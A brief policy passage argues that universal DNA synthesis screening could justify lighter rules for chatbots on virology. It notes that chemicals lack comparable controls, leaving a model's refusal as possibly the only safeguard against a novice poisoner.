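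Better controls on materials could justify lighter rules for models, but only for the weapons those controls cover. If Congress made reliable DNA screening universal, it could reasonably set lighter rules for chatbots that discuss virology, which would benefit researchers. Chemicals have no comparable system, and the main security programme for chemical facilities has lapsed. A novice who wants to poison people with chemicals from an ordinary shop may face no safeguard except the model's refusal to help.
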